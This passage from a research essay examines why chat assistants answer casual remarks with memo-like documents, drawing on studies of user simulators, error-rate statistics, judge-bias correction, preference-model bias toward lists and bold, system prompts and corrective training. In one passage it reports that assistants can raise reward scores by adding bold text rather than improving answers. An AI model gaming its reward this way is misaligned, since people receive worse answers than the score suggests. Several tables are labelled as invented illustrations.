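Simulators also wrote more like the real user when that user was polite, made few typing mistakes and opened with a long message, that is, when the user already wrote like a language model. In the published version of *Real or Robotic?*, Ivey, Kumar and colleagues (2026) conclude that simulators cover only a narrow range of human dialogue. That range probably excludes someone who types "third email to my landlord about the boiler n still nothing".

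The models in that study date from 2024, and they wrote only one message per conversation. More recent work suggests that the problem has persisted:

- In *AutoSim* (2026), simulated search users wrote 37.5 words per message, compared with 12.8 for real ones. Telling the model to be terse, or showing it real messages, changed the averages, but a classifier could still easily tell the simulated sessions from real ones. The gap closed only when the researchers changed the model's weights.
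- Simulated customers in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) were wordy, polite and patient, and gave all the relevant facts at the start. Service agents succeeded with real people 63.6% of the time and with simulated ones up to 77.8% of the time.
- Naous, Laban and colleagues (2025), in *Flipping the Dialogue*, found that better assistants make worse simulated users. When they replaced the usual simulator with a model trained to write like a user, GPT-4o's score on coding and mathematics conversations fell from 74.6% to 57.4%.
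- *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (2026) compared 24 simulators with real users on coding and writing tasks and found a large gap.

All of these studies involve users with a task, and the figures for small talk might differ. But a simulator that turns a 13-word message into a 38-word one removes much of what makes a remark look casual, so it would be a poor source of messages for a genre test. It could still supply the ordinary turns before the message being tested, if the tester checks their length and tone against real chats.

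### How certain an error rate is

Suppose a model replies to 200 casual messages and readers label 30 of the replies as documents. The error rate is 15%, but another 200 messages of the same kind would give a slightly different figure. The Wilson interval gives a range of true rates that are compatible with the result:

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

Here *p* is the observed rate, *n* is the number of replies, and *z* is 1.96 for a 95% interval. With *p* = 0.15 and *n* = 200, the interval runs from about 10.7% to 20.6%. The tester can rule out a rate of 5% but can't say whether this model is better than one that scored 18%.

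Small tests give much less precise estimates. *NC-Bench* has only 20 examples of acknowledgements such as "got it" in everyday conversation. Llama 3.2 3B passed 11 of them, a rate of 55% with an interval from about 34% to 74%. Llama 3.1 8B passed 12, but the difference is too small to show that it handles acknowledgements better.

The formula also assumes that the replies are independent. Ten replies to each of 20 messages make 200 replies, but if the model nearly always handles a given message the same way, they provide little more information than 20 replies would. With 3 errors in 20, the rate is still 15%, but the interval runs from about 5% to 36%. Testers therefore learn more from new messages than from extra replies to the old ones, although some repetition helps find messages that the model handles inconsistently.

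### Correcting for a judge's mistakes

A model judge adds another source of error. Suppose it flags 90% of the real errors and passes 90% of the sound replies, and 30 of the 200 replies are real errors. It will flag 27 of the 30 errors and 17 of the 170 sound replies, or 44 in total, and the tester will report an error rate of 22% instead of 15%. When errors are rare, even a fairly accurate judge tends to overstate the error rate, because there are many more sound replies to flag by mistake than errors to miss.

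Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, show how to remove this bias with a formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978. If *f* is the share of replies that the judge flags, *s* is the share of real errors it flags and *c* is the share of sound replies it passes, then

corrected rate = (f + c − 1) / (s + c − 1)

In the example, this gives (0.22 + 0.9 − 1) / (0.9 + 0.9 − 1) = 0.15. The tester has to estimate *s* and *c* by having people label some replies that the judge has also labelled, and those estimates are uncertain too. With 100 real errors and 100 sound replies labelled by hand, Lee and colleagues' method gives an interval from about 5% to 24%. That is roughly twice as wide as the interval the tester would get if people labelled all 200 test replies instead of the judge.

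Running this judge on thousands more replies would not bring its margin of error below 6 or 7 percentage points either way, while 200 human labels give about 5. A judge that passed 98% of sound replies would be worth using, since its margin could fall to about 3 points. Lee and colleagues also recommend labelling a small pilot set first to find out which kind of mistake adds more uncertainty, then focusing most of the remaining labelling on that kind. When errors are rare, this usually means labelling more of the sound replies.

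The correction can still mislead a tester who compares two versions of a model. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns against assuming that the judge is equally accurate on both. Suppose a developer trains a model to stop using headings, but it still gives briefings, now in chatty prose. The model still makes 30 errors in 200 replies, but they are harder to spot, and the judge now flags only 15 of them. It also flags 17 sound replies, so the raw rate falls from 22% to 16% although the model has not improved. To detect this, the tester needs people to label replies from both versions and should report the judge's accuracy on each.

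### When a correction moves the errors

A correction for genre errors can reduce one kind of error and increase the other, as can the instruction to end every reply with a question. In an invented example, a tester has 200 minimal pairs, each with a casual remark and a version that requests a document. A developer changes the system prompt to make the model more conversational.

| | Before the change | After the change |
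|---|---|---|
| Document-style replies to 200 casual messages | 30 (15%, interval 10.7–20.6%) | 8 (4%, interval 2.0–7.7%) |
| Chatty replies to 200 document requests | 6 (3%, interval 1.4–6.4%) | 40 (20%, interval 15.0–26.1%) |
| Total errors | 36 | 48 |

The change made the model chattier with everyone, including people who asked for a letter. If a pair passes only when both replies are right, 164 to 170 pairs passed before the change and 152 to 160 passed after it. The exact counts depend on how many pairs had errors in both replies, but the model did worse on this measure after the change regardless of that number.

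The rise in total errors from 36 to 48 in 400 replies could be chance, but the fall in the first row and the rise in the second are both too large for that. Since the same messages appear before and after, the tester can also count how many went from pass to fail and how many from fail to pass. This is more sensitive than comparing the two overall rates.

The total also holds only if users send equal numbers of both kinds of message. At these rates, the change reduces total errors only if casual remarks make up more than about 61% of the two kinds combined. A companion app might meet that condition, but a writing tool almost certainly wouldn't.

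The two errors may not be equally bad. Someone who gets an unwanted memo can scroll past it, while someone who asked for a letter and got a friendly remark has to ask again. With equal numbers of each kind of message, the change removes 22 errors of the first kind and adds 34 of the second, so it is worthwhile only if an unwanted document is more than about one and a half times as bad as a missing one. The tester can't decide that for every product, but a developer with both rows can work it out for their own.

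## Where the errors come from and what corrects them

A developer who finds that a model answers 15% of casual remarks with a document still doesn't know what to change. The fault could come from the comparisons people made between responses during training, from training against flattery, or from the instructions a product sends with every chat. The evidence is strongest for the comparisons, because researchers can test a preference model directly.

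### Lists, bold and length

A preference model usually turns the scores of two replies into a prediction with this formula:

P(people prefer A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

If a reply with headings scores 2 and a plain one scores 1, the reward model predicts that about 73% of people would choose the reply with headings. If layout affects the scores, an assistant trained on them learns the layout too.

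Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *From Lists to Emojis*, first looked for signs of this in existing comparisons. In about 50,000 votes on Chatbot Arena, a site where users choose between two models' replies, the winning replies averaged 192 words and the losing ones 160. In a set that GPT-4 judged, the averages were 325 and 239. Both the users and GPT-4 also tended to favour bold text and lists, GPT-4 usually more strongly. These counts can't show that anyone likes length for its own sake, because a longer answer often contains more information.

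To test the effect of layout alone, the researchers then took replies that contained bold text or a list, removed that formatting, and asked several judges to choose between the two versions. They used 200 pairs for each feature. A judge unaffected by layout would choose each version about half the time.

| Judge | Chose the version with bold | Chose the version with a list |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Critic | 99.3% | 88.8% |
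| ArmoRM | 98.0% | 50.5% |
| FsfairX | 95.5% | 68.5% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 89.5% | 75.8% |
| OffsetBias | 77.5% | 84.0% |
| Zephyr | 37.5% | 50.0% |

The bias was common in 2024 but not universal. OffsetBias is a version of FsfairX that other researchers retrained to remove several different biases. The retraining weakened its preference for bold text but strengthened its preference for lists, so correcting some biases can worsen another that nobody is measuring.

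Very little data created the bias toward lists. Zhang and colleagues removed every comparison containing a list from a training set, and the resulting preference model chose lists 51% of the time. They then added pairs in which the version with a list was always marked as better. When these pairs made up 0.14% of the data, roughly 100 pairs, the figure rose to 71.5%, and at 0.7% it reached 77.5%.

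Assistants trained with these preference models used more bold and more lists, even with the preference model whose training data contained neither, probably because that model still slightly favoured bold. The effect was larger when the assistant repeatedly wrote new replies and trained on their scores. One round with 20,000 prompts had about as much effect as ordinary training with 60,000, and further rounds added more. Zhang and colleagues suggest that an assistant can raise its score more easily by adding bold than by improving the answer.

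One correction splits the score into a quality part and a format part. Training makes their sum predict people's choices, while a penalty keeps the quality part from varying with the number of lists or bold words. The format part absorbs that influence and can be left out. The correction reduced how often a preference model chose bold from 89% to 50.5%, and lists from 92.5% to 53%, while accuracy on a general test of preference models barely changed. Deleting every comparison that contained bold or a list worked equally well against the bias, but it discarded 57% of the data and lowered accuracy.

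To correct genre errors, a preference model should learn when a list suits the conversation, rather than become indifferent to lists overall. It should usually prefer a list when someone asks for a packing list and a reply without one when someone mentions a jigsaw. A model that chooses lists exactly half the time overall could still get both cases wrong.

### Comparing preference models with people

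A model's strong preference for lists is a fault only if people don't share it. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) therefore reports both human and model choices on the same pairs, using 100 questions for each of five features.

GPT-4o rewrote an answer to strengthen one feature, such as length, and then rewrote the result to weaken that feature again. The researchers compared the two rewritten versions so that any side effects of rewriting would appear in both. Three people judged each pair, and the main measure was how often a preference model disagreed with the majority.

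On average, the models disagreed with people in 39.4% of pairs. Disagreement was above 50% for jargon and vagueness, and lowest for lists, at about 15%. The models chose the version with a list 89.5% of the time, and people liked the lists about as much.

That result changes the likely explanation for the unwanted memo. At least for these questions, the preference models' tendency to favor lists reflected human preferences. The models may have learned a sensible preference from people who asked for information, then applied it to remarks that call for something else. In a sample of 2,500 comparisons from the models' training data, people chose the structured reply 65.5% of the time when only one of the two replies was structured.

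To correct a preference model, Bharadwaj and colleagues start with comparisons in which neither reply has the unwanted feature. They use GPT-4o to add the feature to the losing reply, then train the model to choose the original winner over the altered reply.

| Feature | What the rewritten reply does | Change in disagreement with people, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Vagueness | Makes many broad claims with few specifics | −22.8 |
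| Jargon | Uses technical terms without need | −17.1 |
| Length | Says the same thing in more words | −3.4 |
| Flattery | Praises the question and agrees with the user | +3.8 |
| Lists | Turns prose into numbered points | +4.7 |

Average disagreement fell to 32.5%, and scores on a general test stayed about the same. The improvement was mostly on jargon and vagueness. On lists and flattery, the models had already matched people or been slightly stricter, and the correction made them too strict. These two increases in disagreement amount to about four or five pairs in a hundred, so they could be partly chance. The method still has an obvious weakness for this purpose, because the added list appears only in the losing reply, whatever the user asked for.

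### The missing test on casual talk

Neither study tested whether preference models favour lists and length too much in casual talk. Bharadwaj and colleagues selected only single, grammatical sentences ending in a question mark for lists, jargon and length. That rule would exclude a message like "finally finished the jigsaw. one piece missing, obviously", which is two ungrammatical sentences with no question mark.

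A suitable test would collect choices from people and preference models on both kinds of message. The percentages here are invented.

| Message | People choose the list | The preference model chooses the list | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual questions | 85% | 88% | 3 points |
| Casual remarks | 5% | 60% | 55 points |

In this example, the model chooses lists less often in casual talk than elsewhere, but its error is far larger there. A tester who looked only at how often it chose lists would conclude that the error was smaller in casual talk. The relevant figure is the difference between the errors in the two settings.

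The pairs would be harder to write than those in the published studies, because nobody can turn "Of course there is. It's always the last one." into a numbered list without adding content. The tester would have to compare a natural chatty reply with a natural briefing, then use a second set of pairs, in which both replies are the same length, to see how much of the preference comes from length. Raters should also imagine that they sent the remark, because someone grading "the better response" may reward the briefing for its effort.

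### When casual style disappears

Training stages before or after the comparisons could also cause these errors. Kou and colleagues studied ten families of open models whose developers had released a copy from every stage. They gave each copy 287 requests, written in standard, informal and formal English and in several dialects, and kept the content the same.

They measured how much a model's replies changed with the style of the request:

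match = (feature rate in replies to the styled request − feature rate in replies to the standard one) / (feature rate in the styled request − feature rate in the standard one)

A match of 0 means that the style made no difference, and 1 means that the replies differed as much as the requests did. Phrases copied from the request didn't count. Blevins's finding that ChatGPT over-adapts on nouns doesn't contradict these results, since much of that adaptation could come from repeating the user's words.

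Training on comparisons lowered the match to informal English in all ten families. In the 7-billion-parameter OLMo-2, the match was 0.413 before any assistant training and 0.009 after the comparisons. The starting figure depends heavily on how the researchers presented the request, and it was 0.023 in another of their measurements. The match to formal English was still 0.141 after the comparisons, so the model matched a formal user much more than a casual one. Five deployed chatbots scored at most 0.053 for informal English.

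The effect of each training stage is clearer for British spelling. The same model's match fell from 0.171 to 0.120 after training on example conversations, then to 0.058 after training on comparisons. Training on problems with checkable answers barely changed it, leaving it at 0.060. This is some evidence against the idea that training on mathematics and code makes assistants stiff, though developers of the largest models may do far more of this training.

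All 287 messages in the study were requests, and someone who wants help may not mind a standard reply. The study partly explains why assistants sound formal, but it can't show where they learned to treat a remark as a request. Comparisons also do some good. Ariel and Laban found that comparisons greatly reduced a model's habit of offering comfort in place of help.

### The dispute over training against flattery

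Vibesbench points to a different part of training, arguing that developers' efforts to stop models flattering users made newer models worse at conversation. This is plausible, because a preference model might penalise the ordinary agreement of small talk as flattery. Suppose a user writes, "jigsaws are the best hobby and i won't hear otherwise". A model that has learned to avoid agreeing might answer, "They can be relaxing, though the best hobby depends on what you value", which would be tiresome to hear from a friend.

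Bharadwaj and colleagues' results give this some support. People chose the flattering replies about half the time. The preference models chose them slightly less often, and training against flattery increased their disagreement with people. Three general-purpose models acting as judges erred in the opposite direction, choosing the flattering reply about 75 to 85% of the time. But the flattery in these pairs was much more effusive than "ha, yes", and the researchers didn't report training an assistant with the corrected preference models.

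Vibesbench's own evidence consists of leaderboard positions and anecdotes. A model can fall on a leaderboard because competitors improved or voters asked more questions about code. Rankings also depend on the judge's taste. When Zhang and colleagues ranked eight systems with a preference model, then corrected its bias towards bold text and lists, one system rose four places and Llama 3 70B fell three, though their replies hadn't changed. Anecdotes can show that a newer model gave a cold reply, but not which part of its training was responsible.

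Training against flattery also can't explain all of the stiffness. Ramnauth and colleagues recorded wordy, assistant-like small talk from models already available in early 2024. Zephyr, a small model from 2023, dropped from 0.422 to 0.013 in its match to informal English during training. It learned from comparisons that GPT-4 had scored for following instructions, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. The honesty score may have penalised some flattery, but flattery wasn't a separate target.

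The possible causes predict different errors, which gives a tester a way to separate them.

| Possible cause | What should change in replies to casual remarks | What to vary |
|---|---|---|
| Preference for lists and length | More headings, lists and words, even in replies that agree with the user | Comparisons that reward layout |
| Training against flattery | Less agreement and more caveats, with little change in layout | Comparisons that penalise flattery |
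| Training on checkable problems | More errors after that stage | The copy of the model, before and after the stage |
| The system prompt | More or fewer errors without any retraining | The prompt alone |

The best experiment would train four assistants from the same starting copy. The first would get ordinary comparisons, the second would also get comparisons that penalise flattery, the third would get ordinary comparisons with the layout bias removed, and the fourth would get both changes. If document-style or argumentative replies rose from 15% to 25% only where the training penalised flattery, that would be strong evidence for Vibesbench's explanation. With 200 remarks per assistant, a difference of that size would be unlikely to arise by chance.

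The tester should also include false remarks, such as praise for Goldblum's performance in *Jurassic Park III*, a film he isn't in, because a developer who restores easy agreement could also bring back real flattery. The model should agree with harmless opinions and still correct false claims.

### Instructions in the system prompt

Rewriting the system prompt is the easiest correction because it requires no training. Willison (2026) writes in his blog post *Changes in the system prompt between Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7* that Anthropic is the only major AI company that publishes the prompts for its chat products. OpenAI publishes general rules for its models but not ChatGPT's prompt, so versions of that prompt can't be compared in the same way.

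The two prompts compared here come from Anthropic's *Indicaciones del sistema de Claude Opus 4.5* (2026) and *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 5* (2026). The page titles are in Spanish and Indonesian, but the prompts are in English.

| Subject | Opus 4.5, January 2026 | Opus 5, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Lists | On request, or when essential to a complex answer; none in reports or explanations unless requested | On request, or when they make a complex answer clearer |
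| Casual conversation | Natural sentences; a few are enough | No separate rule on length or layout |
| Length in general | No general rule on brevity | Brief and focused, with a summary unless the user wants depth |
| Questions | Preferably no more than one per reply | No more than one per reply |
| A user who wants to stop | No rule | Respect it and don't try to get another message |

Anthropic's rules for Opus 4.5 address the memo about Ian Malcolm almost directly. The Opus 5 prompt is looser about lists and relies on brevity in every kind of exchange. The prompts don't explain the change, but Anthropic may have relaxed the rule because the newer model uses fewer lists by default, or because users missed having them.

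Opus 5's instructions also include "knowing when to focus on emotions or practicalities". A genre test measures that judgement, but the prompt doesn't explain how to make it. By 30 October, Anthropic had added instructions to write plainly, the way a knowledgeable person talks, and to avoid repeating or paraphrasing the user's messages. The second instruction could discourage the reply that Ariel and Laban rated well for the angry coworker scenario, which went back over what had happened.

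Willison traces the rule about letting users leave to Opus 4.7, released in April 2026. Anthropic also added a request for concise replies and an instruction to attempt a task when only minor details are missing. The prompts contain less about ending conversations too early. Opus 5's instructions include asking specific, relevant questions, but the tester should check that brevity and the rule about leaving don't together cause more conversations to end too early.

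The removal of an instruction from a prompt is weak evidence that the model no longer has the fault the instruction was meant to correct. Anthropic dropped a rule against words such as "genuinely" from the Opus 4.7 prompt, and Willison presumed that the new model no longer needed it, but the first prompt for Opus 5 included the rule again.

These prompts show only how Anthropic wants the models to behave. Anthropic's evaluation of Opus 5 found that its replies were longer and more detailed than desirable in some conversations about reducing harm. The evaluation didn't test the brevity rule, but its finding is a reason to measure the length of replies rather than assume it. Anthropic also notes on its *System prompts* page that updates to the prompts don't apply to the API, which other companies use to build products on Claude. A cooking app that uses Opus 5 therefore gets none of these rules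 unless its operator writes them.

A tester can measure what the rules do by running the same minimal pairs through the API twice, with and without the published prompt. The result will only approximate the app because, as Willison points out, the published text omits the descriptions of the model's tools. The test would still show whether an instruction makes the model write fewer documents in response to casual remarks without also shortening the documents people ask for.

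Instructions can only bring out abilities a model has, and those abilities sometimes survive training. When Kou and colleagues asked OLMo-2 to reply in African American English, it used features of the dialect at 57% of their rate in real texts, compared with about 1% when they didn't ask. But the three models Ramnauth and colleagues studied wrote like assistants even when instructed to make small talk, and drifted further from it as the chat went on.

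### A second model that watches the conversation

Ramnauth and colleagues responded to that drift by adding an observer, a second copy of the model that checks the first one's replies during the chat. GPT-3.5 Turbo played both parts. The system works as follows:

1. The speaking model drafts a reply, with the same "friendly companion" prompt as before.
2. A program measures the draft. It checks the length against a limit and counts names and descriptive words, with the volunteers' own messages as the standard. It also estimates how closely the draft relates to the previous reply, and how similar it is to words such as "help", "assist" and "information".
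3. It scores the tone by combining a score for the whole reply with scores for its sentences. The result runs from −1 to +1, and a draft at −0.75 or below is too negative.
4. If the draft fits small talk, the system sends it.
5. If it doesn't fit, the observer writes a new instruction, such as a request for a lighter tone. Usually the user still gets the faulty draft, and the instruction affects only later replies.
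6. When a draft is far outside the limits, the observer can make the speaking model rewrite it, up to three times. The system does this sparingly to avoid delays.

The volunteers from the first study had 50 more conversations by text. The observer stepped in on 120 of the 250 replies, or 48%, but required a rewrite of only 14. In the other 106 cases, the user saw the reply that had triggered the correction. Even so, raters found the replies shorter, less specific, more positive and more coherent than those of ChatGPT-3.5 alone, and closer to human ones on all four scales.

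The comparison has some weaknesses. The researchers set several of the limits using the same volunteers' earlier chats, so the system might fit other people less well. They also didn't test a length limit by itself. Wordiness was one of the largest faults in the original replies, so a length limit alone might have produced much of the improvement with very little effort.

Ramnauth and colleagues then put the system into Jibo, a small tabletop robot. Twenty-five people had three conversations with each version. Twenty-one complained about the ordinary version's replies, often because it kept offering help, and 23 described the observer version's replies with words such as "relevant" and "natural". Another 100 people watched videos of five of the participants and rated both versions out of 10.

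| Quality | Advantage of the observer version, in points |
|---|---|
| Like casual chat | 1.84 |
| Human-like | 1.53 |
| Natural | 1.50 |
| Responsive | 1.01 |

These are solid gains, but all 100 raters saw the same five pairs of videos. GPT-3.5 is also very old, and a current model might gain less because it starts out better.

The main problem with using this observer for a general assistant is that it treats every conversation as small talk. If a user asked for a fourth email to the landlord, the observer would probably flag the email as too long and too specific, and push the model towards chat. A general-purpose observer would first have to determine what the user's message called for. It could answer the four questions used to label the test set, then check the draft against those answers. But an observer that is a copy of the speaking model may misread the message in the same way.

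It would also make every reply slower and more expensive. A developer could limit this by checking only suspicious drafts, such as a reply with headings to a short message that contains no question. In a text chat, the forced rewrite matters more than the delayed advice, because a user who makes a passing remark and gets a memo-style reply may not send another message.

### Training on pairs that pull in both directions

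Training takes the most resources, but if it succeeded, the model would need no extra instruction or second model. Kou and colleagues (2026) test a method called calibrated accommodation pairs, which trains a model to match a user's dialect without exaggerating it or using it with everyone.

They start with the model's own Standard English reply to a request, then rewrite it twice without changing the content. One rewrite has about as many dialect features as the user's message, and the other has dialect in every sentence. These versions allow three kinds of comparison.

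| User writes in | Preferred reply | Rejected reply | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dialect | Matches the user | Standard English | Teaches the model to adapt |
| Dialect | Matches the user | Dialect in every sentence | Discourages caricature |
| Standard English | Standard English | Dialect in every sentence | Keeps dialect out of other users' replies |

Half of the added pairs are the kind in the first row, and the other two kinds make up a quarter each. The added pairs are a third of all the training comparisons. The researchers trained the 1-billion-parameter OLMo-2 with direct preference optimisation, which trains the assistant on comparisons without a separate preference model. They compared the result with a control and with one-sided training, in which the dialect reply always won. The test used 300 new requests.

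| Measure | Control | One-sided pairs | Calibrated pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match to dialect features left out of training (0 to 1) | 0.002 | 0.045 | 0.176 |
| Singlish (colloquial Singapore English) features, relative to the user's rate | 0.00 | 2.59 | 0.79 |
| African American English features, relative to the user's rate | 0.00 | 0.18 | 0.17 |
| Dialect features per 100 words, for Standard English users | 0.01 | 0.57 | 0.01 |
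| The same, when a user has asked for Standard English | 0.00 | 0.96 | 0.68 |

The calibrated pairs made the model adapt more and kept dialect out of replies to Standard English users. Its score for following instructions didn't fall. But the method met only two of the five criteria the researchers had set in advance. It failed the criteria for matching the user's rate of dialect use, following changes in that rate, and stopping when a user asked for Standard English.

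The method also worked poorly on a larger model, Qwen3-8B, so it hasn't been shown to scale. It raised the match by only 0.017, just short of the required 0.02, while one-sided pairs raised it by 0.154.

The most useful results for other corrections come from leaving out parts of the training data. Without the pairs against caricature, the match rose by 0.583, but the model used more than seven dialect features per 100 words even when asked for Standard English. Without the pairs for Standard English users, almost all of the gain disappeared. Training on the matching replies alone, with nothing to compare them against, had no effect. The training data apparently had to show the same style as right for one user and wrong for another.

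The amount of data also mattered. In an earlier experiment with one-sided pairs, adding as much as 14% had no measurable effect, but adding 33% did. Zhang and colleagues had shifted a preference model with 0.14%. The two results aren't directly comparable, because one is about how a model writes and the other is about how a model chooses between finished replies. Bold text is also a much simpler pattern than a dialect. Still, a developer shouldn't assume that a few hundred good examples will correct an assistant just because a few hundred bad ones can bias its preference model.

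The same design could be adapted to genre errors. The replies in this example are constructed.

| Message | Preferred reply | Rejected reply |
|---|---|---|
| "third email to my landlord about the boiler n still nothing" | "Three emails! Has he even read them?" | A finished fourth email |
| "third email to my landlord about the boiler n still nothing" | "Three emails! Has he even read them?" | "omg landlords are THE WORST lol" |
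| "third email to my landlord about the boiler n still nothing. write me a 4th" | A finished fourth email | "Three emails! Has he even read them?" |

The last row guards against over-correction, where a model becomes chatty even with people who want a document. Bharadwaj and colleagues' pairs have no such row, which may be why their correction overshot on lists.

Kou and colleagues tested only dialect, so we don't know whether this would work for genre. Their preferred and rejected replies had the same content, but in a genre pair, one reply might be a remark about the landlord and the other a finished email, which have almost nothing in common. A model could learn a shortcut from such pairs, such as writing an email only when the message contains the word "write". The developer should therefore vary how the training messages ask for documents, and keep some kinds of conversation out of training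 to use as tests. For example, a model trained on complaints about landlords and lost parcels should also be able to respond to somebody's good news.
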